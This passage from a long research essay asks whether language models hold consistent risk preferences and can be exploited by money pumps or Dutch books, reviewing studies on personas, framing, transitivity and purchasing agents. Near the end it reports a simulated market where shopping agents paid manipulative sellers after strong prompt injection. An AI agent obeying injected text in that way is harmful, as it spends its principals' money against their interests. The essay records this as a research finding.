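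The prompts in the studies that used real papers instructed the model to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the loss aversion in the abstract may simply have followed this instruction. This objection applies less to the currency studies, whose prompts asked for the model's own preferences.

The number of sessions also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat each session as the equivalent of one human participant. But 100 sessions with the same model and prompt are 100 draws from the same probability distribution. They show precisely how the model responds to that prompt but give little information about how it would respond to a different one.

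Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research papers on human biases may become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments support this only for papers in the prompt. To find out whether papers in the training data have the same effect, someone would have to train models with and without them.

The effect also depended on how the model answered. In a follow-up, GPT-4o gave its decisions on all six coin tosses together instead of after each one. The reported behaviour then made a clear difference only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so that refusing cost nothing on average. The loss aversion in these studies is therefore far from a standing disposition. The tendency to copy reported choices is a better candidate for one, since it appeared in both models and for both currencies, even when the report was uninformative.

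### What different personas have in common

Even if personas rank options differently, the weights might contain a single underlying set of preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for one in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

The researchers gave each model pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which task it chose to do. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and tasks whose activations lie further along that direction get higher predicted utilities. For the default assistant in Gemma, the predictions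 had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities of tasks that the probe had not seen in training, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.

Gilg and colleagues then used prompts to give Gemma other personas, including an "evil" one. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so it tended slightly to prefer what the assistant avoided. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.243, whereas a probe that could only detect the assistant's preferences would have failed. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma played the assistant, and the order reversed when Gemma played the evil persona.

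By adding the same direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, Gilg and colleagues could also move the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas. So the personas appear to share some of the mechanism that marks an option as preferred, even though they prefer different options.

That sharing is partial, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. A probe trained on any one of the seven personas predicted each of the others better than the similarity of their utilities would suggest, but these personas came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant in the larger Qwen model with a sadistic persona that further training had built into the weights, and there the probes barely transferred in either direction. Changing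 Qwen's activations along the probe's direction also did not control its choices in the same way. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress its personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one keeps them separate.

Some writers picture the personas as masks on a single underlying agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, we might expect probes trained on different personas to detect them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of them. This result removes one reason to treat the weights as an agent with its own preferences, but it does not rule out such an agent, because a linear probe could miss preferences that the network stores in a more complicated form.

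The tasks in this experiment were not gambles, so the results don't show whether a risk bias would come from the machinery the personas share and appear under every persona, or change with the persona as the ranking of tasks did.

### Wording, roles and settings

Rewording a prompt can reverse a risk bias even when the persona stays the same. In Payne's experiments, each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same average payoff, and had one version about gains and another about losses. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the version about losses. In the sports scenario, the five models together chose the safest play 89% of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest play 86% of the time when the team was behind. In a scenario about changing careers, the effect went the other way, and the models chose the safe option in 87% of answers about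 losses and 42% of answers about gains. A scenario about a business merger showed hardly any difference.

The sports result probably overstates the bias. A coach whose team is 15 points down with two minutes left has a good reason to gamble, because a safe play will still lose the game. The two versions therefore differ in the situation they describe as well as in wording.

Translating the prompt is a cleaner test of whether the bias belongs to the model. Payne presented models with the same border dispute in English and in French. In English, they took a risky option in 75% of answers about losses and about 33% of answers about gains, a gap of 42 percentage points. In French, the shares were 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 points. If the models had a settled attitude to territorial losses, translation would not have removed most of the gap.

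This framing effect vanished in Payne's purely mathematical version. But in that version GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 could answer that they were indifferent, and always did, while the stories required a choice. An indifferent chooser who has to pick may break the tie using any small cue in the wording. o3 worked out the averages correctly in about 85% of its answers to the military scenarios and still took more risks over losses, so calculation alone did not remove the effect either.

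Personas can affect choices in ways the prompt's writer did not intend. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models a questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and money later. Heroin users discount the future about twice as steeply as other people. As expected, prompting the models with the persona of a heroin user made both somewhat less patient when they answered directly.

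When the two models reasoned before answering, they went in opposite directions. The smaller, with 4 billion weights, preferred $20 today to $400 in a week. On 24 of the 27 questions, it never switched to waiting, even when the later sum was 20 times the immediate one. The larger, with 8 billion weights, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. When offered $54 today or $54 in 117 days, it chose to wait and gave impulse control as a reason. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that it drew on stories of recovery, in which patience is a virtue.

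So naming a persona in a prompt does not determine which character makes the choice. Given the same few words, one model played an impulsive drug user and another played a patient in recovery. The reasoning did not reliably predict the choice either. In one answer, the smaller model argued for taking $14 today and then chose to wait for $280.

Even the order of the options can determine a model's answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, presenting the options in both orders. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, one of the small Qwen models gave the same answer in both orders 92% of the time. With a two-year deadline, it always picked whichever option came first, so its answer changed in every pair. Larger and more recent models are much steadier, but not under every condition. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 gave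 the same answer in 100% and 98% of pairs with the two-year deadline, but GPT-5.4's figure fell to 73% with a 50-year deadline.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used newer models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, which Meta released in August 2026. It compared their choices in 15 questionnaires, ten established and five new, with their choices in three games, where the model and a scripted partner shared a resource or contributed to a common fund. The paper's statistical model estimates what a language model values separately from the errors it makes, such as planning only one round ahead or repeating its last move.

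Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the questionnaires, but almost none in the games. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the models were generous and would have predicted their choices in the games badly. Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others.

Abels and colleagues also tested 24 personas with different priorities, such as money, equality or the environment. The priorities the researchers estimated from the models' choices broadly matched those in the prompts, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92. But a persona meant to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.985 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, and 0.423 in a game about using up a shared resource. These results concern sharing and the environment, so they don't establish whether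 the same models have stable attitudes to risk. They do show that current models' preferences can depend on the setting even when the persona is the same.

### How to test for a standing disposition

These experiments suggest a way to test whether the A-and-D pattern is a standing disposition. The two pairs of gambles must always have the same wording, persona and stakes. Otherwise, consistent answers can look like a violation, as in the case of the investor and the poker player.

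1. Ask about each pair many times in separate calls, without a persona and without any mention of how people choose. Avoid Kahneman and Tversky's own numbers, which the model may have seen in training. A sure £2,700 against an 80% chance of £3,600, followed by a 30% chance against a 24% chance, has the same structure. The pattern is present if the majority answer switches from the higher chance in the first pair to the larger prize in the second.
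2. Swap the order of the options and change their labels. A model that picks whatever comes first will produce the pattern in one arrangement and lose it in another.
3. Change the wording. The gambles can be investments, lottery tickets or bare numbers, and can appear in another language. The test should also describe the smaller chance in two stages, as a 30% chance of receiving the 80% gamble, because a money pump presents it that way.
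4. Change the persona. A cautious retiree and a professional gambler may rank the gambles differently without either of them being inconsistent, so the thing to look for is whether each persona shows the combination.
5. Change the stakes, and put a price on the choice. An expected-utility maximiser may take the sure payment when the sums are large and gamble when they are small, but it will not show the A-and-D combination at any one level. Charging a fee for the preferred option shows how strong the preference is. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's first study, more than half of the copying disappeared when it became expensive.
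6. Add a sentence about what most people choose, then reverse it. If the model's choices reverse too, they are tracking the sentence.
7. Ask about both pairs in one conversation, so that the first answer is in the context when the model gives the second.

If a model chooses an option in 60 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result barely shows a majority. A test with four wordings, three personas, two orders, three levels of stakes, and a human cue either present or absent has 144 combinations. With two questions and 100 runs each, that makes 28,800 calls, as many as Rios-Sialer and colleagues collected across their 30 models. When resources are limited, adding wordings is more useful than repeating the same one, for the same reason that weakens the statistics in the currency studies.

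The conditions under which the pattern survives indicate which chooser it belongs to.

| Where the pattern appears | What the bias belongs to |
|---|---|
| Only in one wording, or only after a sentence about what people choose | The prompt |
| In every wording, but only under one persona | That persona |
| In every wording and under every persona, but only in separate calls | The weights, although single conversations are consistent |
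| In all of these conditions and within one conversation | The weights, the personas and the conversation alike |

Real results will be less clear-cut. A pattern might appear in three wordings out of four, or fade as the stakes rise. No natural threshold marks where it becomes a standing disposition, and reporting the conditions in which it fails is more informative than averaging over all conditions. An average can also hide opposite effects. If the opposite framing effects in Payne's sports and career scenarios had been equally strong, their average would have shown no effect.

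### Why copying does not settle the question

How a model acquired a bias doesn't determine how widely the bias applies. A person may pick up a dislike of gambling from their parents and keep it for life. Likewise, a bias the model copied from people can be a standing disposition if the pattern is common enough in the training text to appear under every persona and in every wording of the prompt.

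A model can copy a bias from its context or in training, and the source affects how long the bias lasts. A bias copied from the context disappears when that context is removed, as GPT-4o's loss aversion did when the prompt contained no report of human behaviour. If the model copied the bias in training, it is in the weights and present in every call, although a particular prompt may be needed to bring it out. Yechiam and Tarabeih demonstrated copying from the context, so we cannot conclude from their results that biases learned in training are equally easy to remove.

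A disposition can also be confined to some contexts without being copied from anyone. The small Qwen model that picked the first option did so only for some deadlines, which looks more like a quirk of processing than a human attitude to delay. So the fact that a bias wasn't copied from humans is no evidence that it will persist.

A bias can also be dependable in one setting without appearing in every setting. Suppose a bank runs a model as a trading agent and begins every call with the same instruction to act as a cautious adviser. If the adviser reliably shows the A-and-D pattern, the pattern will be present at every choice point in that bank's trading, even if it vanishes when the instruction changes. It would then fail the test for a standing disposition, but a trader who deals only with the bank could still rely on it.

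## Whether an imitated bias can be pumped

The trader who deals with that bank only needs the model to keep accepting offers, however it acquired its bias. Whether it does depends on whom the model imitates. It may imitate a crowd, answering like one kind of person on one call and another on the next, or it may imitate a single person from the first offer to the last. The model can lose money either way, but through different trades.

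### Imitating a crowd

In Goldstein's cycle, the model imitates a crowd. Given three new options, X, Y and Z, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each with probability 0.6.

Suppose ten people hold the rankings in Goldstein's mixture in the same proportions, four with X-Y-Z and two each with Y-Z-X, Z-X-Y and Z-Y-X. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet six of the ten prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to Z, and six prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century. A model that always gives its most likely answer in effect takes a majority vote on each question, so its preferences can form a cycle even if nobody it learned from had cyclic preferences.

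Suppose the model holds X and a trader charges $1 per swap. The trader offers Z for X, then Y for Z, then X for Y. If the model answers each offer in a separate call and always gives its most likely answer, it accepts all three and ends up with X again, $3 poorer.

If the software samples a fresh answer for each call, the model accepts any given offer with probability 0.6. A trader who repeats each offer until the model accepts it needs an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, offers per swap, so collecting three fees takes five offers on average.

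The trader does much worse if the model's first draw fixes its ranking for a whole conversation. With the ranking X-Y-Z, the model refuses to give up X. With Z-X-Y or Z-Y-X, it pays once to get Z and then stops. With Y-Z-X, it pays once for Z and again for Y. On average, the model pays 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 fees, and each time it gets an option that it ranks higher than the one it gave up.

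| How the model answers | Average fees | Can the trader go round again? |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer, separate calls | 3 in 3 offers | Yes |
| Fresh sample, separate calls | 3 in 5 offers | Yes |
| One ranking for the whole conversation | 0.8 in total | No |

The model doesn't have to settle on a full ranking at the start to escape the pump. It is enough for each answer to take account of the earlier ones, which is how Goldstein's agent of the context escapes. When the model accepts Z for X, three equally likely rankings remain, and only one of them puts Y above Z. The chance that it accepts Y for Z is therefore one third, not 0.6. If it does accept, only Y-Z-X remains, and it will refuse to go back to X.

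These figures assume that the fee does not change the odds. But a model may choose Z with a different probability when asked whether it would pay a small fee to have Z instead of X than when asked which it prefers. If mentioning a fee cut the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.3, the sampling model would pay an average of three fees in ten offers. The model that always gives its most likely answer would pay nothing, because that answer would now be no.

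A model whose answers are sampled also loses money when there are only two options. Suppose it chooses X over Y with a probability of 0.6. When it holds Y, it takes 1.67 offers on average to sell it X, and when it holds X, it takes 2.5 offers to sell it Y. The model therefore pays two fees in about 4.2 offers, or 0.48 fees per offer, compared with 0.6 for the cycle of three. Even a model that chooses the less favored option one time in ten would pay two fees in about 11 offers. So a loss under sampling is not evidence of cyclic preferences, because most of it may come from random variation in the model's choices.

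Goldstein says that a sampling model becomes open to money pumps once it gives some probability to two different rankings. This is true for back-and-forth trades, but two rankings are not always enough for a cycle of three. If the rankings are X-Y-Z and X-Z-Y, the model may pay to switch between Y and Z, but it never gives up X.

A limit on probabilities helps to distinguish a crowd from a single chooser with cyclic preferences. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so in any mixture of rankings the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. In Goldstein's example they add up to 1.8. If a model made each choice in the cycle 90% of the time, they would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of consistent people could produce. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025)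 uses an equivalent inequality to test language models.

Goldstein suggests that humans might one day use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI system, and that the pump could work even if the system knew about it. But a language model's knowledge of the pump would have to be in its weights or its context, where it could change the probabilities that the pump relies on.

### Imitating one person

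A crowd of consistent people cannot produce the A-and-D pattern in the same way. Each member who prefers A, the sure $3,000, to B also prefers C to D, so A and C get the same share of the votes, and D cannot win a majority if A does.

A sampling model could still answer like one member of the crowd when offered D for C and like another when offered A for B, but this would earn the trader very little. Let p be the share of the crowd that prefers A and C. The model has probability 1 − p of paying $10 to swap C for D and, after a heart, probability p of paying $10 to swap B for A. With the average payments used earlier, the account loses (1 − p)(52.5p − 40) dollars per attempt. The loss peaks at about 74 cents, when p is 0.88, and the account makes money if p is below about 0.76. A chooser that accepted both swaps every time would lose $12.50 per attempt.

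A persona can be that chooser. Suppose a prompt asks a model to play a typical participant in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, and the trader makes every offer in one conversation. The participant pays for D and, after a heart comes up, pays again for A. The account loses the money whether or not anything in the network prefers A to B. The conversation also doesn't protect the model as it did in the cycle, where a model that had chosen Z over X and Y over Z could see from its own answers that it should refuse X for Y. The two swaps here involve different pairs of gambles, so the model can accept both without obviously contradicting itself.

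Giving a model a role doesn't guarantee that it chooses consistently, however. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' spending choices substantially less consistent with any utility function.

The record of earlier trades could also end the pump. After a heart, the context shows that the participant has just paid $10 to swap a chance of A for a chance of B, and that the trader now asks for another $10 to reverse the swap. A stubborn character might refuse and keep B, which leaves the account better off on average.

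Calculation may stop it too. *Revealed Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models widely violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but that those that generate more reasoning before answering comply much better. In a 2026 working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that a prompt asking for rational decisions reduces models' biases. They also found that more advanced or larger models give more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, although large, advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally. A stronger model might therefore imitate the A-and-D pattern more faithfully unless a prompt asks it to decide rationally.

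But a faithful imitation of people would include the ways they avoid the pump. Kahneman and Tversky also described C and D in two stages, as a 25% chance of reaching a choice between A and B, and asked people to decide before the first stage. Most chose A, which amounts to choosing C. A persona that answers as these people did will refuse the first swap if the trader describes D in two stages, so the trader can sell D only by leaving the stages out. The loss then depends partly on that omission, and a money pump is supposed to work without one.

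Repetition causes a similar problem. A person who paid $20 twice to get back to the original ticket would probably become suspicious of the trader. A model that can predict how people choose between gambles can probably predict this suspicion too.

### How often models cycle

Song and colleagues looked for cycles in the choices of ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Someone who ignores such a small change in the odds will choose the larger prize between any two neighboring gambles. If the same person notices the difference in odds between the first and last gambles and prefers the safer one, their choices form a cycle.

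The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They then compared two transitive models of the answers with a model that allowed cycles. Of 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all for versions that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions.

These models are old, and the method may have missed some inconsistencies because Song and colleagues combined the answers from the two orders. A model that always picked the first option would have appeared to choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, which does not violate transitivity.

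Newer models also rank simple investments consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models had to choose, in a single token, between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. All of them were risk averse, and their transitivity scores were perfect or nearly perfect.

The models did worse on two other tests. Moving a portfolio to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio could also change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. This second effect violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different principle from the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster found these effects only when a model was close to indifferent,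 and its ranking otherwise stayed fairly stable.

A trader could still exploit the effect of position. Suppose a model is nearly indifferent between two portfolios and picks whichever comes first. If the trader always lists the portfolio on offer first and the one the model holds second, the model will swap every time. This pump needs only two options and doesn't require a cycle in the model's ranking of clearly different portfolios. The fee for each swap has to be small, because the model only swaps when the effect of position outweighs the fee.

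Results on moral questions are much less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse moral violation. Each story broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. They built six sets of stories of decreasing severity and presented each set in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities directly from the first token of each answer.

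In 36 of the 60 sets, the most likely answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. In the other 24, a model that always gave its most likely answer would have made choices that contained a cycle. A model that tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400, so 36 is far more than chance would produce. When Wasson and colleagues required at least 90% of the probability on every pair to go to the answer that fitted the ranking, only 8 sets passed, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2.

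Reversing the order of the stories changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, the principle whose violation Grok had ranked worst fell to second from last.

Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A trader deals with one offer at a time, so the individual sets are the better guide to how a model would trade. But a cycle among moral judgments isn't a money pump in itself, because nobody is paying to replace one wrong with another.

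The difference between the two results is probably due in part to the questions. A portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test has two numbers, and a model that weighs them the same way every time will rank portfolios consistently. The moral stories have no common scale for comparing them. In both tests the models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to reason have sometimes reached different conclusions.

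### What Goldstein's argument assumes

Goldstein claims that any system that selects its answers by token probability must choose inconsistently, at least if its probabilities respect the meaning of sentences and do not settle on one answer. This is a stronger claim than that some models cycle.

To respect meaning, a model must be as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it is raining as to answer "no" when asked whether it is not raining. Early models often failed at this kind of consistency. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT did not recognise when two sentences meant the same thing, and so was open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the chooser's own odds that loses money whatever happens. Goldstein discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space cannot say who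 the first woman in space was. GPT-4 had this problem much less often than GPT-3, which suggests that larger models come closer to respecting meaning.

The moral stories give a more direct test, because Wasson and colleagues checked whether each set of probabilities could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, as in Goldstein's example. Only 13 of the 60 sets could. The test is demanding, though. If a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z with a probability of 0.95 each, it must choose X over Z with a probability of at least 0.9 to pass. A model that chooses X over Z with a probability of 0.6 fails, even though its more frequent choices still rank X above Y and Y above Z. Still, the result means that a mixture of consistent rankings is usually a poor description of these models.

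That doesn't make the models safe from money pumps. Goldstein accepts that probabilities that ignore meaning could produce consistent choices, but only if they ignore it in a particular way. For example, a model might give its most likely answers when comparing X with Y and Y with Z, then force its answer on X and Z to fit. Goldstein thinks training works against this, because forced answers would predict human text less accurately. Wasson and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which a model's ranking changes with the order of the stories. Such a model ignores meaning without becoming more consistent.

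Goldstein's other assumption, that probability stays spread over several answers, is not enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a model has a fixed score for each option, 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, and chooses between any two in proportion to their scores. It chooses X over Y with probability 3/5, Y over Z with probability 2/3 and X over Z with probability 3/4, so its most likely answers do not form a cycle. If it ranked all three by drawing them one at a time in proportion to the same scores, all six rankings would be possible and the most likely would have a probability of only 1/3. The example contradicts Goldstein's claim that a spread over enough rankings guarantees a cycle. A cycle among the most likely answers also requires an option's score to depend on what the model is comparing it with.

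If a model's scores were fixed, adding a bad third portfolio could not change the odds between the other two, but in Buchanan and Foster's tests of irrelevant alternatives it did. The scores of real models therefore depend on which options are being compared, but in that task the dependence was too weak to change the ranking.

GPT-5.2 put at least 90% of the probability on one ranking in half of its sets of moral stories, so the probability does not always stay spread out. Goldstein expects uncertainty to persist because human text is varied and training penalises overconfident predictions. This explanation fits a network that only predicts text better than one that developers have also trained to give answers people like.

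A model's reasoning before it answers further complicates the assumption. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model is unsure which of three hypotheses gives the right probabilities for two events that can't both happen.

| | Weight | First event | Second event | Either event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
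| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers are inconsistent, because the probability that either event happens should be 30% + 40% = 70%, not 30%. If the model traded at these odds, it would pay $30 and $40 for bets that return $100 on the first and second events, and sell a $100 bet on either event happening for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. As Goldstein notes, a person who was unsure between the hypotheses would take the weighted average, which is always consistent.

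A model that reasons could work out the average before it answers. The final token would then be nearly certain, even if the software selected it in the same way. Some uncertainty would remain in the reasoning, since separate runs might start from different hypotheses, but the selection step would not force the model to be inconsistent. Goldstein considers whether a model could become certain of an answer derived from earlier uncertainty, and rejects the idea because training discourages certainty. That reply is weak when the calculation is already written out in the context, since text rarely gives a wrong answer after a correct calculation.

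### Inferred pumps and executed trades

In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper presented a conference paper on Dutch books and money pumps in language models. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they observed that such bets and trades can directly exploit models' inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences, and they corrected the inconsistencies by processing the models' outputs afterwards. A constructed pump shows how much money a model would lose if it traded at the prices its answers imply. The model actually loses money only if someone offers those trades and it accepts them at those prices.

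Andrews and Sarkar (2026) state this difference explicitly in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, with each question in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those odds. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on each of the two ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel, leaving a profit of about 3.3 cents on the three $1 bets.

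The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. All 15 models select tokens by probability, so Goldstein's argument applies equally to all of them and can't explain this hundredfold difference. Adding a news headline about the company to the prompt also made the probabilities less consistent, and details irrelevant to the forecast could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

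Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody could trade on these predictions, so the profits measure inconsistency rather than financial returns. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) likewise calls their Dutch books "a measurement only". The size of a profit also depends on how much the model would bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test, because a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as they like by scaling up all the stakes. This is mathematically true, but a model that states odds of 40% for a $1 bet might refuse the same odds for $1 million.

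The transitivity tests by Song and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster also used hypothetical choices, so any money pump based on their results is an inference too.

To run the A-and-D pump, an experimenter would have to keep a ledger of the model's holdings, draw the card and carry out any swap the model accepted. The loss is the difference between the model's final balance and the balance it would have had if it had refused every offer. Goldstein's prompt for a casino game, which gives the model a budget of $1,000 and lets it buy and sell bets, would be a reasonable starting point.

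The experimenter should also offer the swaps in reverse. A chat model trained to be agreeable might pay $10 to swap C for D and then $10 to swap D for C before anyone draws a card. It would lose $20 and end up with the ticket it started with, even if it had no bias about risk.

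## Who bears the loss

The ledger for such an experiment would record how much money the swaps cost, but not whose money it was. When the dean pumped the professor, the professor accepted the swaps, paid for them and could have stopped accepting them. When a language model accepts swaps, someone else may pay for them, and a third party may be the only one who can change how the model chooses.

### Three roles

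The classical money-pump argument gives three roles to one agent: the chooser, who accepts or refuses the offers; the loser, who ends up with less than they could have had; and the corrector, who can change how the chooser will choose next time. The same loss can therefore reveal a fault in the agent's preferences and give the agent a reason to change them.

In the running example, the chooser pays to swap C for D and then B for A, at an expected loss of $12.50. Who fills each role depends on where the model trades.

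| Setting | Chooser | Loser | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person trading their own money | The person | The person | The person |
| A chat with imaginary stakes | The model, in some persona | Nobody | The user or the developer |
| A purchasing agent with a real account | The model, in some persona | The principal | The principal or the developer |
| An agent with a budget for its own task | The model, in some persona | Whoever supplied the budget, and perhaps the task | Mainly the operator or the developer |

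### A chat with imaginary stakes

Suppose a user runs both swaps with a model in a chat and announces a heart. The $20 in fees exists only in the text. If the model is playing a nervous investor, the investor is $20 poorer in the story and may express regret, but no one outside the story is poorer. A later conversation starts with no ticket and no debt unless the user pastes in the earlier one. The exchange doesn't change the model's weights.

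In 2025 Microsoft tested shopping agents in a simulated market, the Magentic Marketplace, where some sellers tried to manipulate them. According to InfoQ (2025), GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent every payment to the manipulative seller when it used strong prompt injection (planting text that a model treats as an instruction). Ordinary persuasion, such as appeals to authority, also worked on the two smaller models. Neither method is a money pump, because neither relies on inconsistent preferences. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that no direct harm occurred but describes future harm as plausible.

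### A purchasing agent with a real account

If the model trades from a principal's bank account, the principal loses the $12.50. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she ends up with the payments that C would have given her, minus the fees.

The pump may still be a small part of what the agent costs her. If she cares only about average payment, buying D and keeping B on a heart would leave her $40 better off on average than keeping C, whereas the pumped agent leaves her $12.50 worse off. An agent that consistently prefers A to B and C to D can't be pumped in this way, but it keeps C and so misses the $40 too. So $40 of the $52.50 shortfall comes from the wrong attitude to risk and $12.50 from inconsistency. Buchanan and Foster point out that a principal can't specify her preferences in advance for every decision an agent will face. They found that the strength of models' risk aversion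 varied between AI companies, so her choice of supplier can affect which investments she ends up with.

Whether the persona loses anything by its own standards depends on its goal. If it aims to get its principal the best deal, it has failed, even though none of the money was its own. It has lost nothing if it aims only to complete transactions politely, since it completed two of them.

Even when an agent buys something for itself, someone else may pay. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had a budget of $100. One employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The company keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, but the $3 came out of the employee's budget.

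A later conversation that uses the same account starts with a lower balance, though it may have no record of why. The weights have no account, so the losses fall on the principals. If a thousand principals lose an average of $12.50 each to the same bias, the total is $12,500, but no single party bears all of it, and each principal has only a small reason to act. The developer could correct the bias for all of them but has lost none of that money.

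The principal may also have trouble getting her money back. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat purchases by an authorised agent as the user's responsibility. He recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which would cap the loss without changing how the agent chooses.

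### Errors about what a person would pay

In some purchasing systems, a model estimates a person's preferences and another program acts on the estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. They gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked for dollar amounts in two ways.

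One question was how much the person would pay, at most, for an item. The other gave two items with their prices, and the answer was to be how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $300 for hotel X and $250 for hotel Y, and the listed prices are $260 and $190. X is then worth $40 more than it costs and Y $60 more. The price of Y could rise by $20 before the person stopped preferring it, so the answer to the second question should be $20. If the model answers −$15 instead, a program that relies on the first question books Y and one that relies on the second books X.

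Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, in separate calls. They then looked for the set of dollar values that best reproduced the average answers, without assuming anything about which features of an item mattered. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last column counts the pairs of offers, out of 48, for which the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite choices.

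| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

Each of the nine sets of questions had its own description of a person. For five of the models, no single utility function could reproduce the average answers in any set. For Qwen, the test ruled out such a function in only four sets, so random variation probably accounts for part of its large error on hotels.

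The researchers also compared a model's direct answer with the sum of its answers for the intermediate steps. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay $20 to move from offer 1 to offer 2 and $10 to move from 2 to 3, but only $22 to move from 1 to 3 directly. A trader could charge up to $30 for the two steps and then pay a little over $22 to reverse them, making nearly $8 per round. The share of comparisons with such mismatches ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the mismatches were generally smaller than those between the two kinds of question. In a small extra test, splitting a change into 8 or 16 steps produced larger errors than splitting it into two.

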